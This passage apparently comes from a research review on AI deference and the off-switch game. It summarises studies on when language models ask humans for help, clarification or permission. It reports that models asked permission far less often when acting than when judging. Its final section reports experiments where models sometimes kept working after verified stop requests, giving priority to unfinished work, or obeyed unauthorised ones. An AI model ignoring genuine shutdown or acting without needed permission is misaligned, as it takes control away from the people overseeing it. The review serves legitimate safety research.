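However, how often the models requested help hardly depended on the expert's stated accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points when there was no penalty for asking, but the actual change ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. The models also requested help 21% to 94% of the time when the penalty for waiting was so high that a right answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer of their own. This is excessive deference, but it suggests that the models were not deferring for the reason given in the off-switch game. They may therefore not defer more often when the person becomes more reliable.

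Fine-tuning reduced the expected points lost through poor decisions by 59% to 87%, but it made the models less consistent across situations where asking was worth the same. In a separate test, software that decided when to use the expert scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models did when they decided for themselves. The software did no better using the models' confidence on each question than using their average accuracy.

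DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) also found in *Act or Escalate?* that models' estimates of their own accuracy do not determine when they defer. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either acted on them or referred them to a person. When no costs were stated, the accuracy at which the models switched from referring to acting ranged from 53% to more than 90%, and their estimates of their own accuracy did not predict this threshold.

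After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made the right decision in almost every case when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, even on a subject left out of training. Without that figure, it was right only about 84% of the time.

Uncertainty about what a request means is close to uncertainty about what a person wants. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report their uncertainty about the request separately instead of including it in a single confidence score, and told them to ask for clarification when it reached 0.5. In shopping tasks, all five models tested asked better-targeted questions as a result. But GPT-5.1 still asked about only 11% of the unclear requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%.

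Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells a model which piece to place. The models' measured uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague, but the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. In a separate test with 210 people, participants who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of wrong placements. The rate fell to 36% when the message described the piece and the researchers added warnings to the wrong moves. Warnings based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful because that uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. A system that does not show its doubts therefore increases the person's error rate, which weakens the system's reason to defer in the off-switch game.

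Asking for clarification doesn't always help. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models were only slightly less confident about the items they asked about, and people's answers did not improve the models' accuracy.

A model's answers about when to ask for permission may also differ from what it does. Pochampally gave ten models scenarios such as clearing out a downloads folder, where moving a file to the bin may need no permission but deleting it permanently might. Every model asked the user less often when it carried out the task than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When a written policy stated when to ask, the three models tested followed it 97% to 100% of the time. Clear rules may therefore be more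 dependable than a model's own judgment.

### Accepting an interruption

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calibration training changes how a model responds when someone tries to stop it. There also seems to be no direct evidence on whether a model's uncertainty about human values predicts that it will accept an interruption.

The closest evidence comes from tests of how models respond to stop requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) reports 63,000 such tests on seven models during coding and other computer tasks. The models could check whether a request came from their authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on the three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for a single model was 11.7%. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, and explained that they were putting unfinished work first. These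 explanations may not reveal the real cause, but a calibrated estimate of success at the task would not by itself correct that priority.

A model may also refuse to stop because it is unsure whether the request is genuine. On one set of tasks, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. When the models had no way to check the request, every model complied less often on at least one set of tasks. Some of the models that complied most readily with genuine requests also often obeyed unauthorised ones. Better calibration might help a model estimate how likely a request is to be genuine, but it wouldn't need that estimate if it had a reliable way to verify the request.
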